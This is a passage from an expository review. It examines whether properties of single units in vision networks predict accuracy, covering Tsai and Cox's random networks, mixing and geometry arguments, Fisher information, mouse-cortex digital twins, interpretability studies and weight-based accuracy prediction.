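An F-test compares the improvement per added predictor with the remaining error per network. Adding the four intrinsic measures to the extrinsic ones gives F(4, 88) ≈ 1.6, which noise alone would reach about one time in six. Adding the seven extrinsic measures to the intrinsic ones gives F(7, 88) ≈ 18, compared with a usual 5% threshold of about 2.1. The published figures have only two decimals, so the smaller F could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5. The top of that range just reaches the 5% threshold for that test, so the intrinsic measures may still make a small independent contribution.

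The percentages are imprecise. Treating each combined score as a single correlation gives a 95% range of roughly 19% to 49% for the intrinsic set and 60% to 79% for the extrinsic set. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

None of these corrections accounts for the choice of measures. Tsai and Cox tried the random walk on the same 100 networks and left it out when it didn't help. The choice of similarity score for encoding specificity made little difference, so the freedom to choose measures probably had little effect on the results. Only testing new networks with formulas fixed in advance could remove the doubt.

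### What else differs between the two sets

The stimuli are one possible reason for a gap this large. Another is averaging over units, which hides whether the 32 units duplicate one another.

The two sets also differ in the properties they measure. Invariance path potential, selectivity path potential and invariance capacity occur in both, as unit averages around the optimal stimulus in one set and as population measures around a face patch in the other. The population versions have squared correlations of only 0.10, 0.06 and 0.15. If they were unrelated to one another, they would together explain about 31% of the variance, roughly the same as the four intrinsic measures. The strongest extrinsic measures are encoding specificity, explanation power and selectivity alignment, none of which has a counterpart in the intrinsic set. Much of the gap may therefore come from the properties the extrinsic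 measures capture rather than the images they use. Tsai and Cox do not give the separate correlations of the four intrinsic measures within the two-level networks, so the measures cannot be compared one by one.

Explanation power is the most revealing single measure because it is computed on single units and then averaged, like the intrinsic measures, but uses face patches. Its squared correlation is 0.36, as high as that of all four intrinsic measures together. Using the task images therefore seems to help even without analyzing the population. But 0.36 is only about half of the 0.71 reached when the six population measures are added, and those use face patches too. On these figures, both the images and the level of description matter, but the data do not show in what proportion.

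Even the conclusion drawn from explanation power is less secure than it seems, because half of the measure is the optimal stimulus. Tsai and Cox noticed that, in the networks with the highest explanation power, the average of the best-matching 1% of face patches closely resembled the unit's optimal stimulus, although no single patch did. The network with the lowest explanation power did not show this resemblance. They wonder whether a good representation must place optimal stimuli near such averages.

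Some of the resemblance follows from the selection. If one takes patches of pure noise and keeps those that best match a given pattern, their average will also look like the pattern. Photographs differ from noise here only because they vary mostly in coarse areas of light and dark rather than equally in every direction, so an average of selected photographs can reproduce a coarse pattern but not a fine one. A unit with a coarse optimal stimulus will thus tend to get a high explanation power, probably even with photographs of cars or kitchens. One could measure the coarseness of the optimal stimulus without any images of the task, so it may be one source of the 0.32 that the two sets share.

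Tsai and Cox do not report an obvious control, which is to recompute the extrinsic measures with photographs unrelated to faces. If these measures predicted face matching just as well, the advantage would come from natural images in general, and "task-related" would be the wrong description of it. The control would be easy to run because any patch can serve as the imaginary neuron's reference, including noise or a unit's optimal stimulus. It would also provide a kind of measure missing from the 2015 comparison, one that describes the whole population without using the task.

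The measures and the score also share a source of images, because the 10,000 patches for explanation power and the 16 reference faces came from the collection that supplied the test pairs. The measures never use the identity of the people, so they cannot leak the answers, but they can still benefit from peculiarities of the collection. Pinto and Cox point out that it includes only photographs in which an automatic face detector found the face, which favours frontal views. They also cite an experiment in which people matched over 90% of the pairs correctly with the faces masked out. Tsai and Cox's readout had access to the backgrounds too, because its input covered the entire image, while the patches for explanation power came only from the facial regions. This mismatch probably lowers the correlations, and some of the differences in "face matching" may come from the backgrounds rather than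 the faces.

### Architecture as a common cause

The settings that Tsai and Cox drew at random can affect both accuracy and the measures. Wide pooling, for example, blurs the position of features, which makes the original patch harder to reconstruct and lowers encoding specificity. It may also help or harm face matching. If so, encoding specificity and accuracy would correlate across the collection even if neither influenced the other.

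Earlier work on the same family of networks suggests that the settings matter a lot. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, generated 7,500 three-level networks with randomly chosen settings and let each adapt its filters to unlabeled video. On a test of telling cars from planes in images, accuracies ranged from chance to above 80%. They then took the five best of the 2,500 networks that had learned from one set of videos and restarted the learning from different random filters. The accuracies stayed roughly the same, but this test covered only the best designs, and their filters had still gone through a learning phase.

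The same study regressed accuracy on all 52 settings of the networks and found some significant predictors. Settings for pooling, normalisation and the nonlinearity were slightly overrepresented among these, but well within what chance would produce. Tsai and Cox could have run a similar regression on their far smaller set of choices and then tested how much their measures added to it. If the filter sizes and the type of pooling already explained 70% of the variance, the measures would be describing the architecture in other terms. That description could still be valuable because it might show why some settings work, but it would not be evidence that accuracy depends on the tuning of the units as such.

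Other evidence on random networks suggests the same thing. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), a review, reports that random networks are generally insensitive to which particular weights are drawn, and concludes that architecture contributes more to performance than finely adjusted weights do. This conclusion is hard to accept as a general claim, because trained networks far surpass random ones on faces, but it is much more plausible for comparisons among random networks.

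*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) shows that techniques developed to visualise what trained networks represent also work on an untrained one. A visualisation that works without training reveals something about the architecture. This bears directly on encoding specificity, which relies on related reconstructions.

Two experiments could separate the effects of architecture and tuning. One would fix a single architecture, draw its weights 100 times, and check whether the measures still track the remaining differences in accuracy. The other would deliberately change a measure and observe the effect. Tsai and Cox come close to proposing the second experiment when they suggest that forcing a network to be more invertible might improve its performance, but they did not try it.

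### Comparing one-level with two-level networks

The intrinsic measures look far more powerful in the comparison of the two depths, where selectivity separated the two groups of units by 4.73 standard deviations. The 2016 paper replaces this statistic with the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less, and finds the same order. The distance is 6.42 for selectivity, 1.27 for invariance capacity, 0.39 for spectral complexity and 0.07 for invariance.

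Selectivity separates one-level from two-level networks almost perfectly, but it cannot predict accuracy well across all 200 networks, because the two groups differ little in accuracy. The two-level networks were more accurate on average, with a p-value of 0.008, but with 100 networks in each group, that corresponds to a gap of only about a third of a standard deviation. If accuracies in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen one-level network would be more accurate than a randomly chosen two-level network about 40% of the time.

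Tsai and Cox argue that selectivity should help because, when a unit's response falls quickly along some directions and slowly along others, small but important differences between images produce large differences in response. The argument is sensible, but with only two depths to compare, any property that changes with depth will correlate with the deeper networks' better performance, whether or not it contributes to it.

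### How far the result extends

Random filters may not be a good model for deeper networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes an experiment on a larger network and a larger set of images, in which the first few layers had random, untrained weights. Performance fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. According to the paper, other layer sizes or starting weights might do much better, and they did on faces. The best three-level random network of Pinto and Cox reached 84.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, against 81.5% for their best two-level network. Random networks can therefore remain useful beyond two levels on some tasks, but the measures that rank them may not also rank networks with learned filters.

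Tsai and Cox leave open whether the measures would work for deeper networks or for a very different task, such as recognising speech sounds, and they note that the ranking of networks may change from task to task. The choice of task could well affect the comparison between measures too. For instance, a task that depends on fine texture might favour a measure such as spectral complexity over one that gives higher scores for resemblance to coarse patterns.

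Their 2016 workshop paper describes its results as preliminary and names trained, deeper networks as a next step. It repeats the 71% figure but omits the intrinsic-only regression, the 73% for all eleven measures, and the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison, on new random networks or on trained ones. The 34% figure comes from one sentence in the 2015 paper's discussion, with no table, plot or significance test.

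## Why unit properties can leave accuracy undetermined

Several theoretical arguments suggest that the gap between 34% and 71% is not peculiar to one collection of random networks. They show that networks with very different units can be equally accurate, and that networks can differ in accuracy even when their units match. These arguments rest on assumptions about noise, the readout or the task, and where the assumptions fail, the properties of single units may affect accuracy.

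### Mixing the units

If we replace the units with linear mixtures of themselves, a linear readout can compensate with new weights, provided the mixing is invertible, meaning that the original responses can be recovered from the mixtures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this algebraically. Let X be a table of responses with a row for each image and a column for each unit, let W hold the readout weights, and let A be the mixing matrix. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives XAA⁻¹W = XW, which is the original output.

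With two classes of image, a unit's class selectivity index is the difference between its average responses to the two classes, divided by their sum. If class A produces average responses of 1 in unit 1 and 0 in unit 2, and class B produces 0 in unit 1 and 1 in unit 2, the index is 1 for both units. Mixing the units with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) changes the averages to (0.6, 0.4) for class A and (0.4, 0.6) for class B, and the index falls to 0.2 for both units.

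The inverse matrix has the rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3). It turns the old readout weights (1, −1) into (5, −5). For class A, the new readout gives 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1, the same as the old one. The two readouts give the same output for every image, not only for the averages, so the accuracy is the same.

Mixing makes the readout more sensitive to noise that enters afterward. It reduces the distance between the two averages from 1.41 to 0.28, so the readout needs weights five times as large. Suppose the only variation within each class is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, added to each unit after the mixing. The best readout then classifies 92% of images correctly in the original network and 61% in the mixed one. If the noise entered before the mixing, the inverse matrix would unmix it along with the signal, and accuracy would stay at 92%.

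Penalising large weights has a related effect. Ridge regression, a common way to fit a readout, minimises the squared error plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the original network's weights, (1, −1), and 50 for the mixed network's, (5, −5), so the penalty shrinks the mixed network's output more. With λ = 0.1 and targets of 1 and −1, the output reaches 83% of its target in the original network and 17% in the mixed one. Its sign is still correct in both, so the penalty alone causes no errors here. It does cause errors if the readout itself is noisy. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) includes this case in its model of decoding.

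Kornblith and colleagues add that mixing affects training. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which the responses vary most. In the example, the variance that separates the classes shrinks by a factor of 25, so learning the distinction would take about 25 times as many steps at the same learning rate.

Noise and penalties limit how far the mixing example applies, but they do not make the class selectivity index a reliable guide to accuracy. Simply adding 2 to every response of both units also lowers the index to 0.2, while the distance between the averages stays at 1.41.

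| | Original | Mixed | Shifted by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to class A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (3, 2) |
| Average response to class B | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, 3) |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance between averages | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Readout weights | (1, −1) | (5, −5) | (1, −1) |
| Accuracy with later noise | 92% | 61% | 92% |

Harvey and colleagues point out that shifting or rotating the responses never changes the accuracy of a linear readout with a constant term and a penalty on its squared weights.

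The same argument applies to intrinsic measures. Suppose units 1 and 2 are linear, and their optimal stimuli are two different patterns of plain stripes, each with a spectral complexity of 1. The optimal stimulus of a mixed unit is then a plaid, with a spectral complexity of about 1.39. The shift leaves the optimal stimulus unchanged but flattens the curves used to calculate the path potentials. For example, a linear unit with a maximum response of 1 gives a response of 0 at a right angle from its optimum. After the shift, it gives 2 there, and its maximum is 3.

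### Peaks and flanks

A unit is worst at distinguishing similar stimuli around its optimal stimulus, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak.

Fisher information, J, makes this precise. It measures how sharply a noisy response distinguishes a stimulus from its close neighbours, and an unbiased estimate of the stimulus cannot have a standard deviation below 1/√J. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, give the formula for a neuron with Poisson noise, whose spike count has a variance equal to its mean:

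J(s) = τ f′(s)² / f(s),

where f is the tuning curve, f′ its slope and τ the time over which one counts spikes. Let the curve be Gaussian, with peak c, width w and maximum rate R, and with no background firing:

f(s) = R exp(−(s − c)²/2w²), so f′(s) = −((s − c)/w²) f(s).

Substituting these, and writing u = (s − c)/w for the distance from the peak in widths, gives

J = (τR/w²) u² exp(−u²/2).

At the peak, u and J are both 0. The derivative of J is proportional to u(2 − u²) exp(−u²/2), which is also zero at u = √2, so Fisher information is greatest about 1.41 widths from the peak, where the response is exp(−1), or 37%, of its maximum. The curve is steepest at one width, but Poisson noise shrinks with the response, which moves the point of greatest information outwards. If the noise were constant, J would be proportional to the squared slope and would be greatest at one width, where the response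 is 61% of the maximum.

Suppose a hypothetical orientation-tuned neuron has a maximum rate of 50 spikes per second and a tuning width of 20 degrees. Counting its spikes for one second allows a precision of about 3.3 degrees at best, and 6 degrees when the orientation is 10 degrees from the peak. At the peak itself, the formula's lower bound on the error is infinite.

Artificial units have no Poisson noise and normally respond identically each time they receive the same image, but the argument about the slope still applies. Moving a stimulus a tenth of a width away from the peak lowers the response by 0.5% of its maximum. The same step outwards, starting one width from the peak, lowers it by 6%, which gives a readout with limited weights a much larger signal.

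However, neurons sometimes encode stimuli best at the peak of their tuning curves. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) calculated how much a neuron's response to each stimulus reduces uncertainty about that stimulus, on average. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. A medium response might come from a weaker stimulus boosted by noise or a stronger one suppressed by it, whereas a very high response almost always comes from a stimulus near the peak. Yarrow and Seriès find that the flanks are best in large populations and when the alternatives are close together, while the peak is best in small, noisy populations or when the alternatives are far apart. Poor encoding at the peak should therefore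 matter more for telling two faces apart than for telling a face from a kitchen.

Tsai and Cox can also reply that they do measure the flanks, because their paths lead away from the optimum. The objection therefore applies fully only to spectral complexity. But the selectivity path follows whichever change lowers the response fastest, and faces may not differ from one another in that way.

Steeper flanks do not reliably make a population more accurate either. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that doubling the width of every tuning curve in an evenly spaced population halves each slope, so each responding neuron contributes a quarter as much Fisher information. If the stimulus varies in one dimension, twice as many neurons respond and the total halves. If it varies in two, four times as many respond and the total does not change. By the same reasoning, eight times as many would respond in three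 dimensions, and the total would double. Images vary in many more dimensions, so the sharpness of single units is a poor guide to how precisely a population encodes them.

### Averaging over units

Two units that are equally informative on their own can form a good or a bad pair. Suppose each unit's mean response is 1 higher for one of two classes than for the other, and its responses to images of the same class have a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is Gaussian, a readout of either unit alone is right 69% of the time. If the two units also vary independently within each class, a readout of both is right 76% of the time.

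Now suppose the two units' responses have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, perhaps because brighter photographs raise both. If the units prefer the same class, their responses are mostly redundant, and accuracy is only 70%. If they prefer different classes, the readout can subtract one response from the other, which cancels most of the shared variation, keeps the signal, and raises accuracy to 94%. An average of scores computed separately for each unit would be the same in all three cases.

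Neuroscientists know this problem from noise shared by several neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain geometrically that this noise does the most harm when it moves the population response in the same direction as a change of stimulus would. In an artificial network without noise, irrelevant differences between images, such as lighting, have the same effect.

A unit's contribution also depends on what the other units already provide. Butts and Goldman modelled four wind-sensitive neurons of the cricket, whose tuning curves peak 90 degrees apart, and calculated how much information the population loses when one neuron is removed. With the noise level measured in real crickets, the loss was small for stimuli at the missing neuron's peak, because its neighbours already encoded them. At three times that noise, a neuron considered alone best encoded the stimulus at its peak, but its contribution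 to the group was greatest where its curve crossed those of its neighbours. That contribution was greatest at the peak only when the noise was five times the measured level.

However, *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) reviews theories in which a few averages over units are enough to predict a network's performance throughout training. For very wide networks, one such statistic is a table with an entry for every pair of images. Each entry is the product of a unit's responses to the two images, averaged over all units in a layer. For 100 images, the table has 5,050 different entries. Together with similar tables for the training signals, it determines how the network's output changes during training.

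Each unit contributes separately to these averages, as it does to the average spectral complexity. But the table keeps a number for every pair of images, whereas spectral complexity loses that information by reducing each unit to a single number before averaging. Computing the table also requires the task's images.

The simplest case in the review shows why an explanation of performance must take the task into account. A network with a single unit and D weights, w, learns to imitate a "teacher" with weights v on random Gaussian inputs. Its performance on new inputs depends on only two quantities that change with training, Q = w·w/D and R = w·v/D. If the output is linear, the mean squared error is Q − 2R + T, where the task fixes T = v·v/D. If Q and T both equal 1, the error can range from 0, when the two sets of weights are identical, to 4, when they are opposite. Q, which describes the network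 without reference to the task, therefore leaves the error almost entirely undetermined. R measures how well the network matches the task, much as explanation power measures how well optimal stimuli match faces.

These theories assume idealised conditions, such as Gaussian inputs or extremely wide layers that start from random weights. A small network in which a few units have special roles may not behave as they predict.

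### Different tuning, same geometry

The population response to each stimulus can be plotted as a point, and the distances between all pairs of points form the representational geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning of the units determines this geometry, but the geometry does not determine the tuning. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole set of points preserves every distance but can greatly change the units' tuning curves. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the geometry alone determines how well a readout can make any distinction between the stimuli.

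In the earlier example, rotating the averages (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees and adding a constant to unit 1 to avoid negative responses gives (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 0.71). The information that was spread over both units is now concentrated in unit 1, which has a class selectivity index of 1, while unit 2 has an index of 0. The distance between the classes is still 1.41.

A unit with no apparent preference can also be indispensable. In a contrived example, glasses and beards each appear in half of a set of photographs, independently of each other, and the task is to decide whether exactly one of them is present. Unit 1 responds to glasses, unit 2 responds to beards, and unit 3 responds only when both are present. Glasses are equally common in the "yes" and "no" photographs, and so are beards, so units 1 and 2 both have an index of 0. Unit 3 has an index of 1, but a readout of unit 3 alone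 is right at most 75% of the time. A readout that adds units 1 and 2 and subtracts twice unit 3 is always right.

Unit 3 has mixed selectivity, meaning its response depends on several features at once. According to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, neurons with clearly defined tuning are relatively uncommon in the brain. Neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry substantial information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them as populations.

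Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for meaningful features that do not coincide with single units. They grouped the responses of 256 units in an early layer of a trained ResNet50 into clusters, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction in the space of responses. They scored each direction by the similarity of the five photographs that activated it most, using an automated measure of perceived similarity. On average, these directions scored higher than single units. The same method gave a similar result on recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques. The results suggest that single units are not always the natural elements for describing a network, although the scores measure how easily people could interpret a feature, not how much it contributes to accuracy.

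Tuning can change while performance stays constant. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues discuss a model of this "representational drift" in which individual neurons' preferences for places shift dramatically over time, but the similarities between the population responses to those places hardly change. A readout that adjusted its weights could still perform equally well throughout.

Tuning is still relevant to accuracy, because the responses of all units to all task images determine the geometry and, for a given readout, the accuracy. The argument applies to summaries of the tuning, which can differ between networks with the same geometry and match between networks with different geometries.

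### When single units do matter

Real networks apply their nonlinear functions to each unit separately, so units are not the arbitrary axes that the mixing argument assumes. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If the two units receive inputs of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0), and mixing afterwards gives (0.6, 0.4). Mixing the inputs first gives (0.2, −0.2), which ReLU turns into (0.2, 0). The same layers therefore generally cannot produce the mixed responses by mixing their inputs instead, even if mixing the responses makes no difference to the readout.

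Klindt and colleagues use this to explain why some units are interpretable. Three units have eight possible combinations of positive and negative input. ReLU leaves the all-positive combination unchanged and reduces the all-negative one to zero. In three of the others, only one unit stays active, so it has to represent every difference between the images that produce that combination. They therefore expected units that are often active alone to be easier to interpret, and their scores confirmed this. This supports a special role for units in some cases, but they also found that clusters of activity scored higher than units in the same kind of network. Even if units do form a special set of axes, an average property measured along them won't necessarily predict accuracy.

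Kriegeskorte and Wei list further reasons why one set of tuning curves can suit the brain better than another with the same geometry. Firing rates cannot be negative or exceed a maximum, so some rotations of a population's responses are physically impossible. Spikes use energy, and in the example, adding 2 to both units' responses raises their total response to each image from 1 to 5. With Poisson noise, it also makes the variance of the difference between the two responses five times as large. Some tuning curves may be easier to compute or learn, and a recurrent network optimised to track the direction of an animal's head developed bell-shaped ones. Neurons that receive input from only part of a population also benefit when that part contains the information they need.

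Few of these constraints apply to artificial networks by default. A designer can add some of them, for instance by penalising total activity, which favours sparse responses, with few units active at once. Tuning would then reflect the penalty as well as the task, so unit-level measures might track accuracy better or worse. In Tsai and Cox's random networks, no training had aligned useful features with particular units, which removes one reason to expect unit properties to track accuracy closely.

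Their face-matching task nevertheless depends on the choice of units, because it compares the two photographs in a pair element by element before passing the result to the readout. Suppose the responses to the photographs differ by (1, 1) in one pair and by (1, −1) in another. The absolute differences are (1, 1) for both pairs, so a readout that receives only these cannot distinguish the pairs. If the network's units are first mixed as before, the absolute differences become (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), and the readout can distinguish them. Mixing would therefore have changed what the readout could learn, so the mixing argument alone cannot explain why the intrinsic measures did so much worse in the 2015 regression.

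## Trained networks measured without task images

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors on a particular task, whereas nothing about faces had shaped the filters in Tsai and Cox's random networks. Trained units may therefore show traces of their task even when an investigator uses unrelated stimuli. If so, measures made without the task's images could explain accuracy much better in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers have compared the accuracy of trained networks with their units' responses to gratings, with how easily people can interpret the units, and with the weights.

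### Responses to gratings

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which are networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to new stimuli. The recordings came from three mice running freely in an arena. A visual encoder turns each frame of a five-frame video clip into 108 numbers, a recurrent layer of 512 units combines the frames, and a separate linear readout for each mouse predicts the next responses of that mouse's neurons. Lima and colleagues varied only the encoder, trying eight architectures and training each version from three random seeds.

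They then froze the networks and showed the encoders gratings with 16 orientations, 16 phases and 8 stripe widths. They treated each of the 108 encoder outputs as a unit and described its tuning with several measures. One was orientation selectivity,

|Σ r(θ) exp(2iθ)| / Σ |r(θ)|,

where r(θ) is the unit's average response to orientation θ minus its lowest such response. The score is 1 if only one orientation raises the response above that minimum, and close to 0 if the unit has no overall preference. Another measure was the contrast midpoint C₅₀, which they found by fitting the curve

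R(c) = R₀ + Rₘₐₓ cⁿ / (cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

to the unit's response at each contrast c. At C₅₀, the response is halfway between its baseline and its saturation level. Phase sensitivity measures how much the response changes as the stripes slide sideways.

To measure performance, they trained linear readouts on three visual tasks that the networks had not been trained on. Accuracy was 41% to 78% for sorting gratings into eight ranges of orientation, where guessing gives 12.5%. It was 70% to 91%, averaged over contrasts, for detecting a briefly flashed striped patch in a noisy clip, and 51% to 56% for judging which of two directions a cloud of dots moves in. Guessing gives 50% on both of these tasks.

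The table shows how tuning and accuracy correlated across the eight architectures. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published coefficients, with each architecture's average counted as one observation.

| Tuning measure | Task | Correlation | Published p | 95% range | p from eight averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast midpoint | Contrast detection | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.011 |
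| Orientation selectivity | Motion direction | 0.64 | 0.006 | −0.12 to 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Phase sensitivity | Motion direction | −0.51 | 0.056 | −0.89 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Orientation selectivity | Orientation | 0.31 | 0.053 | −0.50 to 0.83 | 0.45 |

The published p-values come from regressions on all 24 networks, corrected for three networks sharing each architecture. With only eight architectures, this kind of correction tends to make p-values too small. There were also at least nine pairs of tuning measure and task to examine, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. None of the correlations in the last column has a p-value that low.

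With only eight architectures, a single one can change a correlation considerably. Performance on contrast detection correlated at 0.88 with how well the networks predicted the mouse neurons. Without ShuffleNet, which scored lowest on both, the correlation calculated from the published averages falls to 0.71 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. In the motion task, five of the eight architectures scored between 50.5% and 51.5%, so the correlation of 0.64 mainly reflects a difference between those five and the other three. The architectures also differ in depth, width and other ways that might affect both tuning and accuracy. Lima and colleagues accordingly describe their correlations as "descriptive trends within the tested model family".

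The strongest correlation was that networks with lower contrast midpoints were worse at detecting faint targets. This is surprising, because a unit with a low midpoint reaches half of its full response with a weaker pattern. The background noise may already bring such units close to saturation, leaving little room for the target to change their response, but nobody has tested this.

The weak correlation for orientation is the most relevant to the 2015 comparison. It is the only one of the four whose readout used the same layer as the tuning measurements, because the readouts for contrast and motion used the recurrent layer. The tuning stimuli and the task images were also both gratings. If unsuitable stimuli alone caused the gap between intrinsic and extrinsic measures, this correlation should have been strong.

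The index may be part of the problem. It subtracts the lowest response, so a unit whose response rises by 1% at its preferred orientation can get the same score as one whose response doubles. The task varied the gratings' phase, stripe width and contrast, and a readout needs orientation to have a large effect on responses compared with those changes. It also needs units with different preferred orientations, and averaging the index over units doesn't show whether their preferences differ.

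Lima and colleagues also measured the population. They showed each network 5,000 video clips and split the variation in the recurrent layer's responses into components, ordered from largest to smallest. They then fitted the power law λₖ ∝ k^(−α) to the variances of components 20 to 200. A small α means that many components contribute. Across architectures, α correlated at −0.81 with how well the networks predicted the mouse neurons (p ≈ 0.015 from the eight averages).

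That correlation concerns how well the networks predict neurons, which they were trained to do, and the paper gives no corresponding figures for accuracy on the three visual tasks. The clips also came from one of the training recordings, so they count as task images when the task is predicting neurons. How well a network predicts neurons is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on a visual task. The simplest encoder and SqueezeNet predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but their readouts identified orientation with accuracies of 78% and 61%.

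### Interpretable units

Another way to describe a trained unit is by how well its responses match something a person can name or predict. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated this for convolutional networks. They assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its response was in its top 0.5%, and compared these areas with the areas labelled with each concept:

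IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this score exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. The photographs are neither optimal stimuli nor the images used to measure accuracy, although many show similar scenes and objects.

Zhou and colleagues then trained linear readouts on the last convolutional layer of several networks and tested them on three other image collections. Networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on all three, but the paper gives no coefficient. The networks formed two clusters. Those trained with human labels had more detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without labels, for instance to colour grey photographs or solve jigsaw puzzles. Nearly all the networks trained without labels were versions of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers,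 while those trained with labels included much deeper networks. The relationship may therefore come from the kind of training or the depth.

When Zhou and colleagues changed AlexNet directly, the number of detectors changed greatly but accuracy barely changed. Randomly rotating the responses of the last convolutional layer, a special case of the mixing described in the previous section, reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. After they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales responses during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer added many detectors but changed accuracy by only about half a point.

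Tests with human participants have not found that people predict unit activations better in more accurate networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, people picked which of two photographs activates a unit more, giving over 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine networks. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ranged from about 60% to 85%. When participants saw, as examples, real photographs that strongly activate the unit, their success did not depend on the network's accuracy. When the examples were synthetic optimal images, their success declined as accuracy rose.

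That decline is the closest these studies come to testing an intrinsic description against accuracy, but it has an obvious alternative explanation. Researchers developed the technique for generating such images mostly on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine networks. GoogLeNet had one of the two highest scores in the synthetic condition. The other belonged to a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, and such training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs.

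*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general flaw in the test. The researchers replaced the photographs that strongly activate a unit with ones from the middle of its activation range, which should have left participants guessing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for units of a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Apparently they could rule out the wrong answer from the other reference images, which showed what the unit does not respond to. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Compared with these baselines, the transformer scored higher, with a gain of about 27 points against 23 for the ResNet-50. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks, so the 2023 finding of no relationship with accuracy is also uncertain.

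According to Colin and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann and others replaced the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity and found that differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

Colin and colleagues designed tests that participants could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's responses as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, so each feature is a direction in the population response rather than a single unit. Across six vision transformers and 377 participants, the three interpretability scores had rank correlations of −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy. None was significant at the 5% level,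 which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.89 in magnitude with six networks.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also compared networks automatically. It found that units were usually less interpretable in smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, but vision transformers in general also had units that were less interpretable.

| Study | Networks | Measure | Relationship with accuracy |
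|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Several, all convolutional | Number of object detectors | Positive |
| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | 9 of mixed types | Human predictions from photographs | None found |
| The same | The same study | Human predictions from synthetic images | Negative |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 transformers | Human location and description of features | Negative, not significant |
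| *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* | Common pretrained networks | Automatic interpretability scores | Positive among convolutional networks |

The sign seems to depend on which networks are in the collection. No single-unit measure in these studies would let someone reliably pick the more accurate of two trained networks.

### Accuracy predicted from the weights

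The strongest evidence that measures without task images can explain accuracy comes from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small networks, roughly 30,000 on each of four image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday photographs). Each network had 4,970 weights and biases in four layers, which they summarized with 56 statistics computed layer by layer. For each collection, they trained a predictor of accuracy on half of the networks.

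The table shows how well several kinds of information predicted accuracy in the other half. Each range covers the four collections.

| Information given to the predictor | R² on new networks |
|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| All seven training settings | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| All weights and biases of the first layer | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| All weights and biases of the last layer | 0.97 to 0.99 |
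| The 56 statistics | 0.98 to 0.99 |

These values are far above the 71% that Tsai and Cox reached with seven extrinsic measures, but the collections of networks are very different. Many of Unterthiner and colleagues' networks had failed to learn. If half the networks in a collection were stuck at 10% accuracy and the rest were spread evenly between 45% and 55%, knowing only which networks had failed would give an R² of 0.99. The actual accuracies were more spread out, but failures were easy to recognise. In networks trained on photographs with two of the three optimisation methods, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in the failed networks and above 0.1 in all the others. All biases had started at zero, so this value partly reflects how far training had moved them.

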